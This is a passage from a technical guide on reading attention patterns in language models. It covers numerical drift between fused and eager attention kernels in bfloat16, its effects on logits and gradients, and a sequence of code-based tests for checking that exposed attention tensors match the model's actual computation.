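This keeps 1,024 numbers per prompt, which take 4 KiB, or about 4 MB for a thousand prompts. Prompts with no repeated tokens should be left out, because they have no pairs to average and the result is NaN. If only a statistic is stored, answering a new question requires running the model again. Saving the prompts with their scores makes it possible to recover the full pattern for a few interesting cases by rerunning only those prompts.

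Some questions need whole patterns from many prompts. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a vision model on 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code models. They cut every context to 256 tokens and kept a quarter of the heads from each layer in each run to get patterns of equal size and a wider variety of code, which also made the data manageable. The 15-billion-parameter model has 1,920 heads, whose patterns take up 240 MiB in 16-bit precision for one 256-token prompt and would take up 240 GiB at 8,192 tokens.

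Even so, all 72 million patterns would fill about 9.4 TB in 16-bit precision. Katzy and colleagues say that generating patterns takes little compute, and the training took less than 100 GPU hours. Using the patterns, they could predict with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task, whether the model's completion would be correct. Because the contexts are short, such a study can't show a head attending to tokens a thousand positions back.

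## Numerical drift between fused and eager attention

Switching a model from a fused kernel to eager attention slightly changes its logits, even if both implementations are correct. The two add numbers in a different order and round at different points, and these small differences carry through later layers. The drift is tiny in 32-bit precision, but in bfloat16, which Llama uses, it can change the predicted token on several percent of prompts. A researcher who compares a fused run with an eager one can therefore mistake rounding differences for a real effect.

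### Where each implementation rounds

A bfloat16 number has 8 significant binary digits, compared with 24 in 32-bit precision. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, about 65,000 times the largest 32-bit rounding error. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 2 apart between 256 and 512.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. GPU kernels avoid most of this error by keeping running sums in 32-bit precision, where rounding errors are much smaller. But each kernel splits its sums differently, so two kernels rarely agree in the last digits.

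The larger differences depend on when an implementation rounds to 16 bits:

| Implementation | Scores | Numbers that multiply the values |
|---|---|---|
| Eager attention for Llama in Transformers | bfloat16 | Weights from a 32-bit softmax, rounded to bfloat16 |
| FlashAttention | 32-bit | Unnormalized exponentials, rounded to bfloat16 |
| SDPA's `MATH` backend | 32-bit | 32-bit weights |
| TransformerBridge for BLOOM | The model's precision | Weights from a 32-bit softmax, rounded to the query's precision |

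The code for the last row is in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/bloom_attention.py* (2026). It uses a 32-bit softmax, which matches Hugging Face's version of BLOOM according to a comment in the code. The code sets this precision with an argument, so softmax precision can differ between models within one library.

FlashAttention seems to round the attention matrix between the two matrix multiplications, although Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, write that fused kernels do not. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, wrote a small model of FlashAttention-3's arithmetic that rounds the exponentials, and it reproduced the kernel's output for the first query bit for bit in all 96 test cases.

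Fused and eager attention both round the numbers they multiply by the values, but only eager attention rounds the scores. Suppose a query has two keys with exact scores of 20.05 and 20.07. A fused kernel gives them weights of 0.495 and 0.505. Eager attention first rounds the scores to 20 and 20.125, and the weights become 0.469 and 0.531. The rounding error grows with the size of the scores. A score near 200 can be off by 0.5, which changes its exponential by up to 65%.

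The other roundings have a smaller effect. The example with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 isolates them, because bfloat16 can hold those scores exactly:

| | Exact | Eager | Fused, in two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that multiply the values | 0.0871, 0.2369, 0.6439, 0.0321 | 0.0869, 0.2373, 0.6445, 0.0320 | 0.3672, 1, 1, 0.0498 |
| Output before the last rounding | 26.209 | 26.230 | 26.208 |
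| Output in bfloat16 | 26.25 | 26.25 | 26.25 |

The fused version is closer to the exact output here partly because two of its exponentials are exactly 1 and need no rounding. A different block size would change which exponentials equal 1. Rescaling between blocks adds a few roundings, but in 32-bit precision. The final rounding gives both versions the same output here. If the exact output had been close to 26.1875, which is halfway between two bfloat16 numbers, the two versions could have differed by 0.125.

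FlashAttention-4 adds another small source of error because it approximates some exponentials with a polynomial. According to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, the polynomial's largest relative error is 0.0088%. Rounding an exponential to bfloat16 can cause an error 44 times as large, so the polynomial should make little difference in a 16-bit model.

### The same effect in the output projection

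Splitting W_O by head also changes when rounding happens. The model multiplies all 4,096 entries of the joined head outputs by W_O, adds the products in 32-bit precision, and rounds the sum once. If we compute 32 per-head results in bfloat16, we round 32 times before adding them.

Suppose three heads add 100.3, −100.1 and 0.05 to one entry of the residual stream. The model sums these contributions before rounding and gets 0.25. Rounding each contribution first gives 100.5, −100 and 0.05, which add up to 0.55. The error is this large only because two big contributions nearly cancel. If the 32 contributions have similar sizes and random signs, their combined rounding error is about the same as the error from rounding the total once.

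The procedure in the earlier section avoids the problem by converting z and W_O to 32-bit precision before multiplying. Its sum should match the layer's output to within roughly one bfloat16 rounding. The `head_result` function, however, rounds every part because it calls the model's own projection once per head.

Turning on HookedTransformer's `use_attn_result` setting changes the logits of a 16-bit model, because the residual stream then receives the sum of the rounded per-head results. The broadcast described earlier also rounds each of the 4,096 products before adding them. Runs being compared should use the same value for this setting.

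### How far the logits move

TransformerLens reports a drift of about 0.001 between eager attention and SDPA in 32-bit precision. Wu and Xu found closer agreement in that format, with every logit matching to within 0.0001. Someone who loads a model in bfloat16 should expect much more drift.

Wu and Xu compared eager and fused attention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In bfloat16, the largest logit difference on each prompt averaged 2.08, and the most likely next token changed on 8.0% of prompts.

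The gap of 2.08 is the maximum over the whole vocabulary, and the token with the largest gap often has no chance of being chosen. A prediction changes only if another token overtakes the leading one. For example, if the leading token is ahead by 0.3, then loses 0.15 while the runner-up gains 0.2, the prediction flips. Wu and Xu confirm that the flips are concentrated on prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

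The 8% figure may also be higher for Qwen2.5 than for other models. Qwen2.5 adds biases to its queries and keys, which can make scores large, and large scores lose the most precision when eager attention rounds them. The measurement is worth repeating on Llama before assuming 8% there.

Drift can appear even when the attention implementation stays the same, because kernels may split their sums differently depending on how many tokens they process at once. When Wu and Xu ran each prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50, the largest logit difference averaged 0.28 and the top token changed on 1.0% of prompts.

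*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a similar test on Qwen3-4B, using 225 multiple-choice questions. Running eight sequences at a time instead of one changed the score of an answer option by a median of 0.25 and at most 1.75. Five or six answers changed, depending on the method, though some changes canceled out in the total score. Repeating a run with the same batch shape gave identical scores. The researchers therefore treat a difference of up to three questions as noise.

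### Which version is more accurate

Two papers seem to disagree about whether fused or eager attention is closer to the exact answer.

In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) compared FlashAttention and baseline attention with plain attention in 64-bit precision, using random queries, keys and values. In bfloat16, FlashAttention deviated from the 64-bit result about ten times as much as the baseline did. The deviation between the two methods grew with sequence length and shrank with larger blocks. Golden and colleagues suspected that FlashAttention's rescaling was the cause, since longer sequences and smaller blocks require more of it.

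In the FlashAttention-3 paper, Shah and colleagues measured numerical error against a 64-bit reference. FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3 were more accurate than standard attention, with a root-mean-square error of 0.00019 compared with 0.00032. They attribute the lower error to the fused kernels' 32-bit softmax.

| | Golden and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | bfloat16 | FP16, with 11 significant digits |
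| Inputs | Random | Random, with 0.1% outliers about ten times as large |
| Error measure | Largest difference in any entry | Root-mean-square over all entries |
| Fused code | Their own numerical re-implementation | The FlashAttention kernels |
| More accurate | Standard attention | FlashAttention |

The coarser format and the worst-case measure would both make errors look larger, but they wouldn't explain on their own why the ranking reversed. A more likely reason is the re-implementation, which let Golden and colleagues choose the precision at each step. The real kernel keeps its running sum and output in 32-bit precision. If their version rounded both to bfloat16 after every block, each rescaling could add an error of up to 0.4%, and the total would grow with the number of blocks, as they observed. This is only a guess, because they validated their version against the real kernel. For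 current kernels, the test by Shah and colleagues is the better guide because it measured the kernels themselves.

The right reference depends on whether the experiment uses eager or fused attention, even though the fused kernel is more accurate. An eager run returns the exact pattern it used. For a fused run, a pattern recomputed in 32-bit precision from the saved queries and keys should be closer to what the kernel used than a pattern from a separate eager run.

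### Gradients drift more than outputs

Golden and colleagues also trained a text-to-image model with each kind of attention and compared the weights. The change from using FlashAttention was 2 to 5 times smaller than the change from training in lower precision. This result and most later work on instability concern only training, but some of the later work also matters for gradient-based attribution.

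Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, investigated a GPT-2 model whose loss exploded after several thousand steps of training with FlashAttention in bfloat16. They changed one part of the algorithm at a time. Computing the head output z in 32-bit precision helped, but processing the whole sequence as a single block didn't, which rules out rescaling as the cause of this failure.

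The backward pass uses z to compute the term D_i = dz_i · z_i, so an error in z affects every score gradient in the row. Rounding errors usually go in both directions and cancel, but Qiu and Yao found a case where they don't. When several scores tie for the largest in a row, their exponentials are all exactly 1, and if the matching values are mostly negative, rounding tends to make the output too negative. In their worked example, a sum of −4.70399 rounds to −4.71875. Over many training steps, these errors push the weights in the same direction. A single pass through a trained model contains such errors too, but they can't accumulate in its weights.

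Chen and colleagues saw a related failure in a 450-million-parameter model. Training with FlashAttention-3 looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 above that of a run with 32-bit attention. Qiu and Yao's fix avoids exponentials of exactly 1 by subtracting a larger number from the scores. It didn't work for this model because the exponentials became too small to represent when the scores were large.

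The error came partly from the saved z again and partly from rounding the score gradients. As in the earlier example, the gradients in each row sum to zero, so any component shared by all the keys cancels when the kernel multiplies the gradients by the keys. But FlashAttention rounds the gradients to bfloat16 before this multiplication, and the rounded values may not sum to zero.

Chen and colleagues give an example with four keys, each with a first entry of 65,536. The score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. The first rounds to 1 in bfloat16, so the sum is −3/1024 instead of 0. Multiplying by 65,536 and by the attention scale of 1/8 gives a query gradient of −24 in that entry instead of the correct 0.

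The blow-up happens only in training, but the gradient error occurs in any backward pass with similar inputs. Chen and colleagues saved inputs from the two worst layers and ran them through several backends. The query gradients from SDPA's fused backends were off by more than twice the size of the correct gradient, while those from the `MATH` backend were off by 0.4%. Outputs were much less affected. On one document, FlashAttention-3's output was off by 0.2% while its query gradient was off by a factor of about 100.

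These layers were extreme cases with very large queries and keys, and most queries put nearly all their attention on one key. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with accurate gradients, the error in the worse of those two layers was 12–13%. In three ordinary 102-million-parameter transformers trained at a normal learning rate, replacing the fused backward pass with a 32-bit one changed the whole model's gradient by at most 0.88%. Gradients through a fused kernel are therefore probably fine for most models, but they are worth checking for a head with saturated attention and large keys.

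The `grad_tap` method from the earlier section avoids much of the problem in the layer under study because it recomputes the pattern and the row sums in 32-bit precision. However, the gradient at z has already passed through the fused backward pass of every later layer. The shortcut that replaces the row sum with (dL/dz_i) · z_i also reintroduces error because it uses the rounded output. In the saturated example, with scores of 10 and 0 and values of 10 and 20, the output of 10.00045 rounds to 10. The correct score gradients are −0.00045 and 0.00045, but the shortcut gives 0 and 0.00045.

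To check a gradient result, we can repeat the forward and backward passes on a short prompt with SDPA restricted to `MATH`.

### When the deployed kernel has low precision

Some kernels round their inputs to 8 or 4 bits to run faster. This rounding causes far larger errors than the choice between fused and eager attention in 16-bit precision. In the test by Shah and colleagues, the 8-bit mode of FlashAttention-3 had an error of 0.0091, about 48 times that of its 16-bit mode. Ordinary 8-bit attention had a larger error of 0.024.

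Zhang, Noto and colleagues (2026), in *Attn-QAT*, measured 4-bit attention on NVIDIA's B200. The format has 15 distinct values, and each group of 16 numbers shares a scale. The output had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with that of a bfloat16 kernel. If the two outputs have the same length, they differ by about 14% of that length. The 8-bit version's similarity was 0.9985, a difference of about 5% under the same assumption.

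Errors of that size can affect a model's accuracy. Without retraining, 4-bit attention lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 81.6% to 76.6%. Qwen3-14B's score fell less, from 74.0% to 72.1%. Training the models with 4-bit attention recovered some or all of the loss.

Running such a model with a bfloat16 kernel changes the computation somewhat. To recompute its attention weights, we have to round the queries and keys as the model does before multiplying them. Zhang and colleagues had to match the rounding in training too, because the backward pass recomputes the attention weights. When they combined a 4-bit forward pass with FlashAttention's standard bfloat16 backward pass, the gradients exploded.

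The kernel computes its LSE from scores with rounded inputs, so combining it with scores from unrounded inputs gives attention weights that may not sum to 1.

### When drift can change a conclusion

Numerical drift is most likely to change the top token when two tokens are nearly tied, because almost any small change can flip their order. An experiment that counts how often an intervention changes the top token may therefore include flips caused by drift. The difference in logits or log-probabilities between the two tokens is a steadier measure, and it shows how close each prompt was to flipping.

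Generated text is also sensitive, because one changed token alters everything after it. If each token had an independent 1% chance of flipping, 63% of 100-token answers would differ somewhere. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how switching the vLLM server from FlashAttention to FlashInfer, another library of fused kernels, affected results on grade-school math problems. The models always chose the most likely token, so sampling played no part.

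| Model | Answers whose text changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, up to 256 tokens | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 512 tokens | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, rerun on the same kernel | 0.86% |

For Qwen3-8B, the median position of the first difference was around character 224. Accuracy changed much less than the text did, with scores of 90.2% and 92.6% at the longer limit. For interpretability, it is usually better to generate the text once and run that fixed text through each version of the model, so that a flipped token doesn't change the rest of the input.

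Running a model on a different server can change more than the attention kernel. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five inference engines and on Transformers, with the same weights, 16-bit precision, one prompt at a time and no sampling. One model's scores on the math problems differed by up to 16.6 percentage points, but nearly all of that gap came from Ollama and LMDeploy. The other three engines were within 0.3 points of Transformers. Pape and colleagues trace the variation partly to default settings for processing logits, so the 16.6-point gap does not measure rounding. Before the generated texts diverged, most engines' log-probabilities for the top token differed from those of Transformers by less than 0.01.

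Small patching effects are the hardest to interpret because drift can be just as large. Suppose removing a head changes a logit difference by 0.1. If the baseline ran on SDPA and the intervention on eager attention, drift alone could have caused the change.

### Using one backend and measuring the noise

The remedy is to run the baseline and the intervention on the same backend, with the same batch shape and number format. If the intervention needs eager attention, the baseline should use it too, even though a fused baseline uses fewer resources and may already exist.

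A good baseline is an intervention that runs the same code as the experiment but should change nothing, such as patching a head's output with its own value from the same prompt. If the saved value came from a different backend, this patch will change the logits, and the size of the change measures the drift in the experiment.

It also helps to measure drift in the quantity that the experiment reports. This code does so for the difference between two logits, on a model that uses SDPA:

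```
from torch.nn.attention import SDPBackend, sdpa_kernel

U = model.lm_head.weight.detach()
w = U[a].float() - U[b].float()           # a and b are token ids

def logit_gap(batch, backend):
    with torch.no_grad(), sdpa_kernel(backend):
        h = model.model(batch).last_hidden_state[0, -1]
    return (h.float() @ w).item()

FLASH, MATH = SDPBackend.FLASH_ATTENTION, SDPBackend.MATH
base = logit_gap(tokens, FLASH)
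rerun_diff  = logit_gap(tokens, FLASH) - base
batch_diff  = logit_gap(tokens.repeat(8, 1), FLASH) - base
kernel_diff = logit_gap(tokens, MATH) - base
```

The code computes the last step in 32-bit precision because bfloat16 logits are too coarse for small effects. *Factorized Context Attention* notes that logits of the size it measured move in steps of 0.125, so an effect of 0.05 could show up as 0 or 0.125.

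The experiment has rounding noise even when `rerun_diff` is exactly zero, which it often will be. Any intervention, however small, changes the numbers that later layers round, and some of them will round the other way. `batch_diff` is a better estimate of this noise, because changing the batch size disturbs the rounding without changing the prompt. `kernel_diff` shows how much an accidental change of backend would add. To measure drift against eager attention specifically, you can call `model.set_attn_implementation("eager")` and run the prompt again.

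Drift varies widely between prompts, so one prompt isn't enough to measure it. Running the code on a few dozen gives a spread to compare with the measured effects. An effect smaller than this spread on each individual prompt can still be real if it has the same sign across many prompts, because rounding noise mostly averages out.

If a result is still in doubt, the model can run in 32-bit precision, though SDPA will then use a different backend because FlashAttention accepts only 16-bit inputs. If the effect stays the same size in 32-bit, bfloat16 rounding didn't cause it.

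Anyone who publishes the result should state the GPU, the number format, the attention backend and the library versions. Pape and colleagues examined 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that few specified the inference software.

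## Checking that the exposed tensors are the model's own

Most mistakes in reading attention raise no error and produce a plausible-looking heatmap. The short series of tests below finds nearly all of these mistakes. The tests work best in the order given, because a failure in an early test makes the later results hard to interpret.

The tests compare the exposed tensors with an ordinary run on the fused kernel. This code saves what we need from layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B:

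```
ref = {}
attn = model.model.layers[5].self_attn
hooks = [
    attn.v_proj.register_forward_hook(lambda m, a, out: ref.update(v=out)),
    attn.o_proj.register_forward_hook(lambda m, a, out: ref.update(z=a[0], out=out)),
]
with torch.no_grad():
    ref["logits"] = model(tokens).logits      # SDPA, without output_attentions
for h in hooks:
    h.remove()
```

If `P` is the pattern from the route under test, the first four tests are:

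```
B, T = tokens.shape
assert P.shape == (B, 32, T, T)                          # 1. shape
P = P.float()
row_gap = (P.sum(-1) - 1).abs().max()                    # 2. rows sum to 1
later = torch.ones(T, T, dtype=torch.bool, device=P.device).triu(1)
leak = P[..., later].max()                               # 3. masked positions

v = ref["v"].unflatten(-1, (8, 128)).transpose(1, 2).float()
v = v.repeat_interleave(4, dim=1)                        # [batch, 32, key, 128]
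z = ref["z"].unflatten(-1, (32, 128)).float()
diff = (P @ v).transpose(1, 2) - z
z_gap = diff.norm(dim=(1, 3)) / z.norm(dim=(1, 3))       # 4. one number per head
```

A batch of three 37-token prompts is a good choice for `tokens` because axes with different meanings then have different lengths, except for the query and key axes.

### Shapes

PyTorch doesn't check what an axis represents, so code written for one shape often runs on another. The tuple-to-tensor change in Transformers 4.54 could therefore break edits as well as reads. For example, the line `output[0][:, 5] = 0` in a hook cleared position 5 in every prompt when `output` was a tuple. Now that `output` is a tensor, the same line clears entry 5 of the residual vector at every position of the first prompt.

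nnterp caught the change because one of its load-time checks covers the shapes of module outputs. Besides that and the row-sum check, Dumas lists two more: whether interventions affect the output, and whether skipping a layer preserves causality. Users can run the full test suite on their own models with `python -m nnterp run_tests`. Dumas warns that subtle bugs in the attention hooks may still get through.

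Documentation can also give the wrong shape. The TransformerBridge structure page from TransformerLens lists `hook_result` as a name for the layer's summed output, whereas HookedTransformer uses that name for the per-head results. If `result` holds the summed output, `result[:, :, 13]` gives entry 13 of that output instead of head 13's contribution.

TransformerLens' page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* seems out of date. It lists aliases only for the queries, keys, values and z, but the June 2026 code has the `set_use_attn_result` method. In a current release, the safest approach is to call that method and confirm that the tensor has four axes.

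The structure page also shows `hook_pattern` without a batch axis, although it shows one for the scores. If a release does drop the axis, `P[0, 13]` is one row of head 0's pattern instead of the whole pattern of head 13.

A shape test can't detect a pattern with its query and key axes swapped, but the next two tests can.

### Row sums and attention sinks

Each row of the attention pattern should sum to 1. In 32-bit precision, the sum should be off by about a millionth. With eager attention in bfloat16, rounding can move it by up to 0.4%.

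A larger gap often means that the tensor holds scores rather than weights, its axes are swapped, or the LSE was computed from different scores. It can also mean that the model is in training mode, where attention dropout sets some weights to zero and enlarges the rest. Calling `model.eval()` turns dropout off.

This test misses every error made before the softmax, because the softmax produces weights that sum to 1 from any scores. In the example with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0, the correct weights are 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.032. Doubling the scale changes them to 0.016, 0.117, 0.865 and 0.002, which also sum to 1. *Fix MQA V2* (laclouis5, 2025) fixed such an error in a hand-written attention module that didn't scale its scores at all. For heads of width 128, that would make the scores 11.3 times too large.

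A model with learned attention sinks fails the row-sum test even when the pattern is right, because some of the weight goes to the sink. If b_h is the sink's score in head h, and the LSE covers only the real tokens, the correct sum is

```
sum over j of P_ij = exp(LSE_i) / (exp(LSE_i) + exp(b_h)) = sigmoid(LSE_i - b_h)
```

In the earlier example, the LSE is 2.408 and the sink is 1, so the row should sum to sigmoid(2.408 − 1) = 0.80. The test for gpt-oss should compare each row's sum with sigmoid(LSE − sink) for that row. Rows that sum to 1 suggest that the code has left out the sink.

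The reference run also has to change for gpt-oss. According to Hugging Face's *GptOss*, the model doesn't support SDPA, so the run needs FlashAttention or FlexAttention. A score function in FlexAttention handles one score at a time and can't add a sink to the whole row, so the library uses the LSE to correct the kernel's output afterwards. A hook on `o_proj` captures z after this correction, but z taken directly from the FlexAttention call is too large, by a factor of 1.24 in this example.

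### Masked positions

Attention weights on masked positions should be exactly zero. An ordinary causal model masks every token after the query token, and padding and sliding windows mask additional positions. Some layers of gpt-oss limit attention to the most recent 128 tokens, so at least one test prompt has to be longer than that to check the window.

In 2024, the Transformers developers fixed a masking error that made Llama attend to later tokens when a user asked for attention weights. For these requests, the model used to fall back from SDPA to eager attention. If all the prompts had the same length, it had already discarded its mask in preparation for SDPA, so the eager code ran without one. Cohere, Gemma, DBRX and OLMo had copied the same logic, and the developers fixed these models and the newer JetMoE too. They also added tests that compare SDPA with eager attention when `output_attentions`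 is on.

The rows of those patterns summed to 1. Multiplying the patterns by the values would also have given exactly the right z for that run, because the model used the faulty patterns. This is why the reference run above doesn't request attention weights.

A custom attention function registered without a mask function has the same problem. Each position can attend to the token it is supposed to predict, as one contributor reports in Hugging Face's *Warn about forgetting attention mask functions*. A surprisingly low loss is therefore a reason to check the mask.

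This test is useless for patterns from `pattern_rows`, which always pass because `pattern_rows` builds its own causal mask. It also misses masks that exclude too much. To test the model's causality without a pattern, we can change only the last token of a prompt and check that the logits at all earlier positions stay identical or nearly identical.

### Pattern times values

The fourth test multiplies the pattern by the values and compares the result with the z that the fused kernel produced. It's the most informative test, because an error in the scale, rotation, query-key norm, soft cap or mask will almost always change z.

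If the pattern comes from the fused run's own queries and keys, `z_gap` should usually be below about 1% in bfloat16, which allows for the kernel's rounding of its exponentials and its output. The gap can be larger for a head whose values nearly cancel. It will also be larger for a pattern from a fully eager run, because the inputs to layer 5 will also differ from the fused run's.

It's worth testing every head. In Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing the pattern with `repeat` instead of `repeat_interleave` matches every query head except 0, 10, 21 and 31 to the wrong key head, so a test on head 0 alone would still pass.

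A failed comparison doesn't show which side has the error, and it can be the fused side. GPT-2 has two settings that control the scale of its attention scores. One, on by default, divides them by the square root of the head's width. The other, off by default, also divides the scores in layer n by n + 1, counting layers from 0. Until 2026, neither setting had any effect under SDPA or FlashAttention. Hugging Face's *Fix GPT2 attention scaling ignored in SDPA/FlashAttention* traces the bug, issue 44380, to the attention module, which never passed its scale to the attention function.

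Suppose a model uses the second setting, and a query in layer 9 has correct scores of 2, 1 and 0. The fused kernel would use 20, 10 and 0, so the first key would get 99.995% of the weight instead of 67%. Eager attention would give the pattern that the configuration specifies, but the fused model's output would be computed from the incorrect scores. A researcher who found this should upgrade the library and rerun the experiment. If the aim is to explain outputs that an old version has already produced, the researcher should study the pattern the kernel used.

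TransformerBridge's own attention code for GPT-2 applies the layer-by-layer scaling, but a May 2026 TransformerLens coverage report shows that the project's tests never ran that line. The code also divides by the square root of the head's width even when the first setting is off. The comparison with z is therefore worth running on the bridge too when a model has unusual settings.

**Errors that leave z unchanged.** In Llama's first layer, two copies of the same token have the same value vector, because Llama doesn't rotate its values. A mistake in the rotation could move weight from one copy to the other without changing z. Calling the kernel again with random numbers as the values avoids this:

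```
q, k = store[5]                                # from tapped_sdpa
R = torch.randn_like(k)
z_R = F.scaled_dot_product_attention(q, k, R, is_causal=True, enable_gqa=True)
diff_R = P @ R.float().repeat_interleave(4, dim=1) - z_R.float()
```

Random values give each token a different vector, so an error in the weights will almost certainly show up in the output. The code here uses SDPA's default scale, which is right for Llama. A model with a different scale needs the `scale` argument, set to the value in the model's code.

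### Per-head results and logits

The fifth test adds up the per-head results and the output bias, and compares the sum with `ref["out"]`. If the difference is the same vector at every position, the bias is probably missing or counted more than once. If the difference varies by position, the weights may have the wrong layout, or the comparison may use the wrong tensor. It is easy to choose the wrong tensor because the bridge's structure page lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. The sum should match only the attention output.

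This sum is correct even if the code splits z into the wrong heads, as the two-head example showed earlier. The fourth test checks for that error by comparing z one head at a time.

The sixth test compares the logits with `ref["logits"]`. A function that only saves tensors should not change the logits at all. If they change, the function has probably caused PyTorch to pick another kernel. With eager attention, the difference should be within the noise floor, measured as in the previous section. For reference, Hugging Face's GPT-2 tests allow a difference of about 0.0001 between eager attention and SDPA, and 0.01 for FlashAttention-2.

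In TransformerBridge, a mismatch may come from compatibility mode. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, the logits no longer match Hugging Face's once that mode has changed the weights. If they match only with `no_processing=True`, the forward pass is fine. Centering the unembedding subtracts the same number from every logit at a position, so it's better to compare log-probabilities when that step is on.

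The comparison should leave out padded positions. In *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user found that upgrading transformers from 4.50.0 to 4.52.3 changed the scores of a classifier built on distilgpt2. The test input had eight padding tokens followed by four real ones. At the first padding position, the first entry of the output went from −0.312 to −0.072, while the printed outputs for real tokens agreed to within about 0.0001. The user had asked for eager attention in both versions, so a switch to SDPA wasn't the cause.

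A reply attributed the discrepancy to changes in the mask and attention code. That fits the symptoms, since the output at a left-padded position depends on how the code handles a fully masked row. An earlier thread, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, describes the same symptom between versions 4.39.2 and 4.48.0. If only the left-padded positions differ, the model hasn't changed for interpretability purposes. But any average that includes those positions, such as a head's mean attention to the first token, will change with the library version.

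Matching logits are not evidence that a pattern computed separately from the kernel is correct, because the model never used that pattern. They are better evidence for the bridge, whose output depends on the pattern it exposes. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new suite that checks the outputs of each bridge adapter against the Hugging Face model. Even an adapter that passes could have a hook name that points to the wrong tensor.

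### An edit that changes the logits

The last test edits the attention pattern and checks that the logits change. If they don't, the tensor is probably a copy, or the hook never fired. The edit should remove a large attention weight, since removing one close to zero may change nothing even if the code is right.

Many wrong edits, such as editing the wrong head, also change the logits. A stricter test is to compare the result with a prediction. Zeroing one attention weight should change that head's output by −a v, as in the earlier formula, and leave the other heads in the layer unchanged. A hook on `o_proj` can confirm both.

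After removing the edit, we should rerun the prompt and check that the logits match the original ones. In TransformerLens, hooks added outside a context manager stay active until the user removes them, so one forgotten edit can affect every later baseline.

### Telling drift from a bug

If a gap is small but larger than expected, running both versions in 32-bit precision usually shows whether rounding or a bug caused it. Llama's bfloat16 weights convert to 32-bit exactly, so the model is the same. A gap caused by rounding should shrink by a factor of thousands, while one caused by a bug should stay about the same.

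Gemma 2's soft cap shows why this is necessary. The cap lowers a score of 5 to 4.983, so if our code omits it, that score is wrong by 0.017. Rounding a score of this size to bfloat16 can cause an error of 0.016, so the bug looks just like drift in 16-bit precision. In 32-bit precision, the rounding error almost vanishes but the 0.017 error remains.

Two things can make this comparison misleading. First, PyTorch can run 32-bit matrix multiplications in a faster format with only 11 significant binary digits, and the gap then shrinks much less than it should. Calling `torch.set_float32_matmul_precision("highest")` prevents this. Second, SDPA switches to another backend in 32-bit precision, so a bug in the FlashAttention path would disappear along with the drift. Comparing two fused backends in bfloat16 can reveal such a bug.

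Running the whole model in 64-bit precision has limited benefit, because Llama's eager code still computes the softmax in 32-bit. For a single layer, we can convert the saved queries, keys and values with `.double()` and pass them to SDPA, which will use its `MATH` backend. `pattern_rows` converts its inputs to 32-bit, so its two `.float()` calls also need to become `.double()`.

You can also check the fourth test by breaking the code on purpose. If it still passes after you double the scale or swap two heads, the tolerance is too loose or the test isn't comparing what it should.

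### What a paper should report

A paper that relies on attention patterns should name the versions of PyTorch, Transformers and any interpretability library, the GPU, the data type, and the method used to get the patterns. If it uses TransformerBridge, it should also say whether compatibility mode was on and, if so, which weight changes that mode made.

The `sdpa` setting in the model's configuration doesn't identify the attention kernel, so the researcher has to restrict SDPA to one backend and report which one. The researcher should also report any layers or runs that used a different backend.

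Reporting the size of the discrepancy in each check is more useful than reporting that the check passed, because readers can then judge whether the effects are large enough to trust. One or two sentences are enough, as in this example with invented numbers: "We recomputed patterns in 32-bit precision from the queries and keys of a bfloat16 run with SDPA restricted to FlashAttention (PyTorch 2.9, Transformers 5.12, A100). Over all layers and heads, the pattern times the values matched the kernel's output to within 0.7%, and saving the tensors left the logits unchanged."
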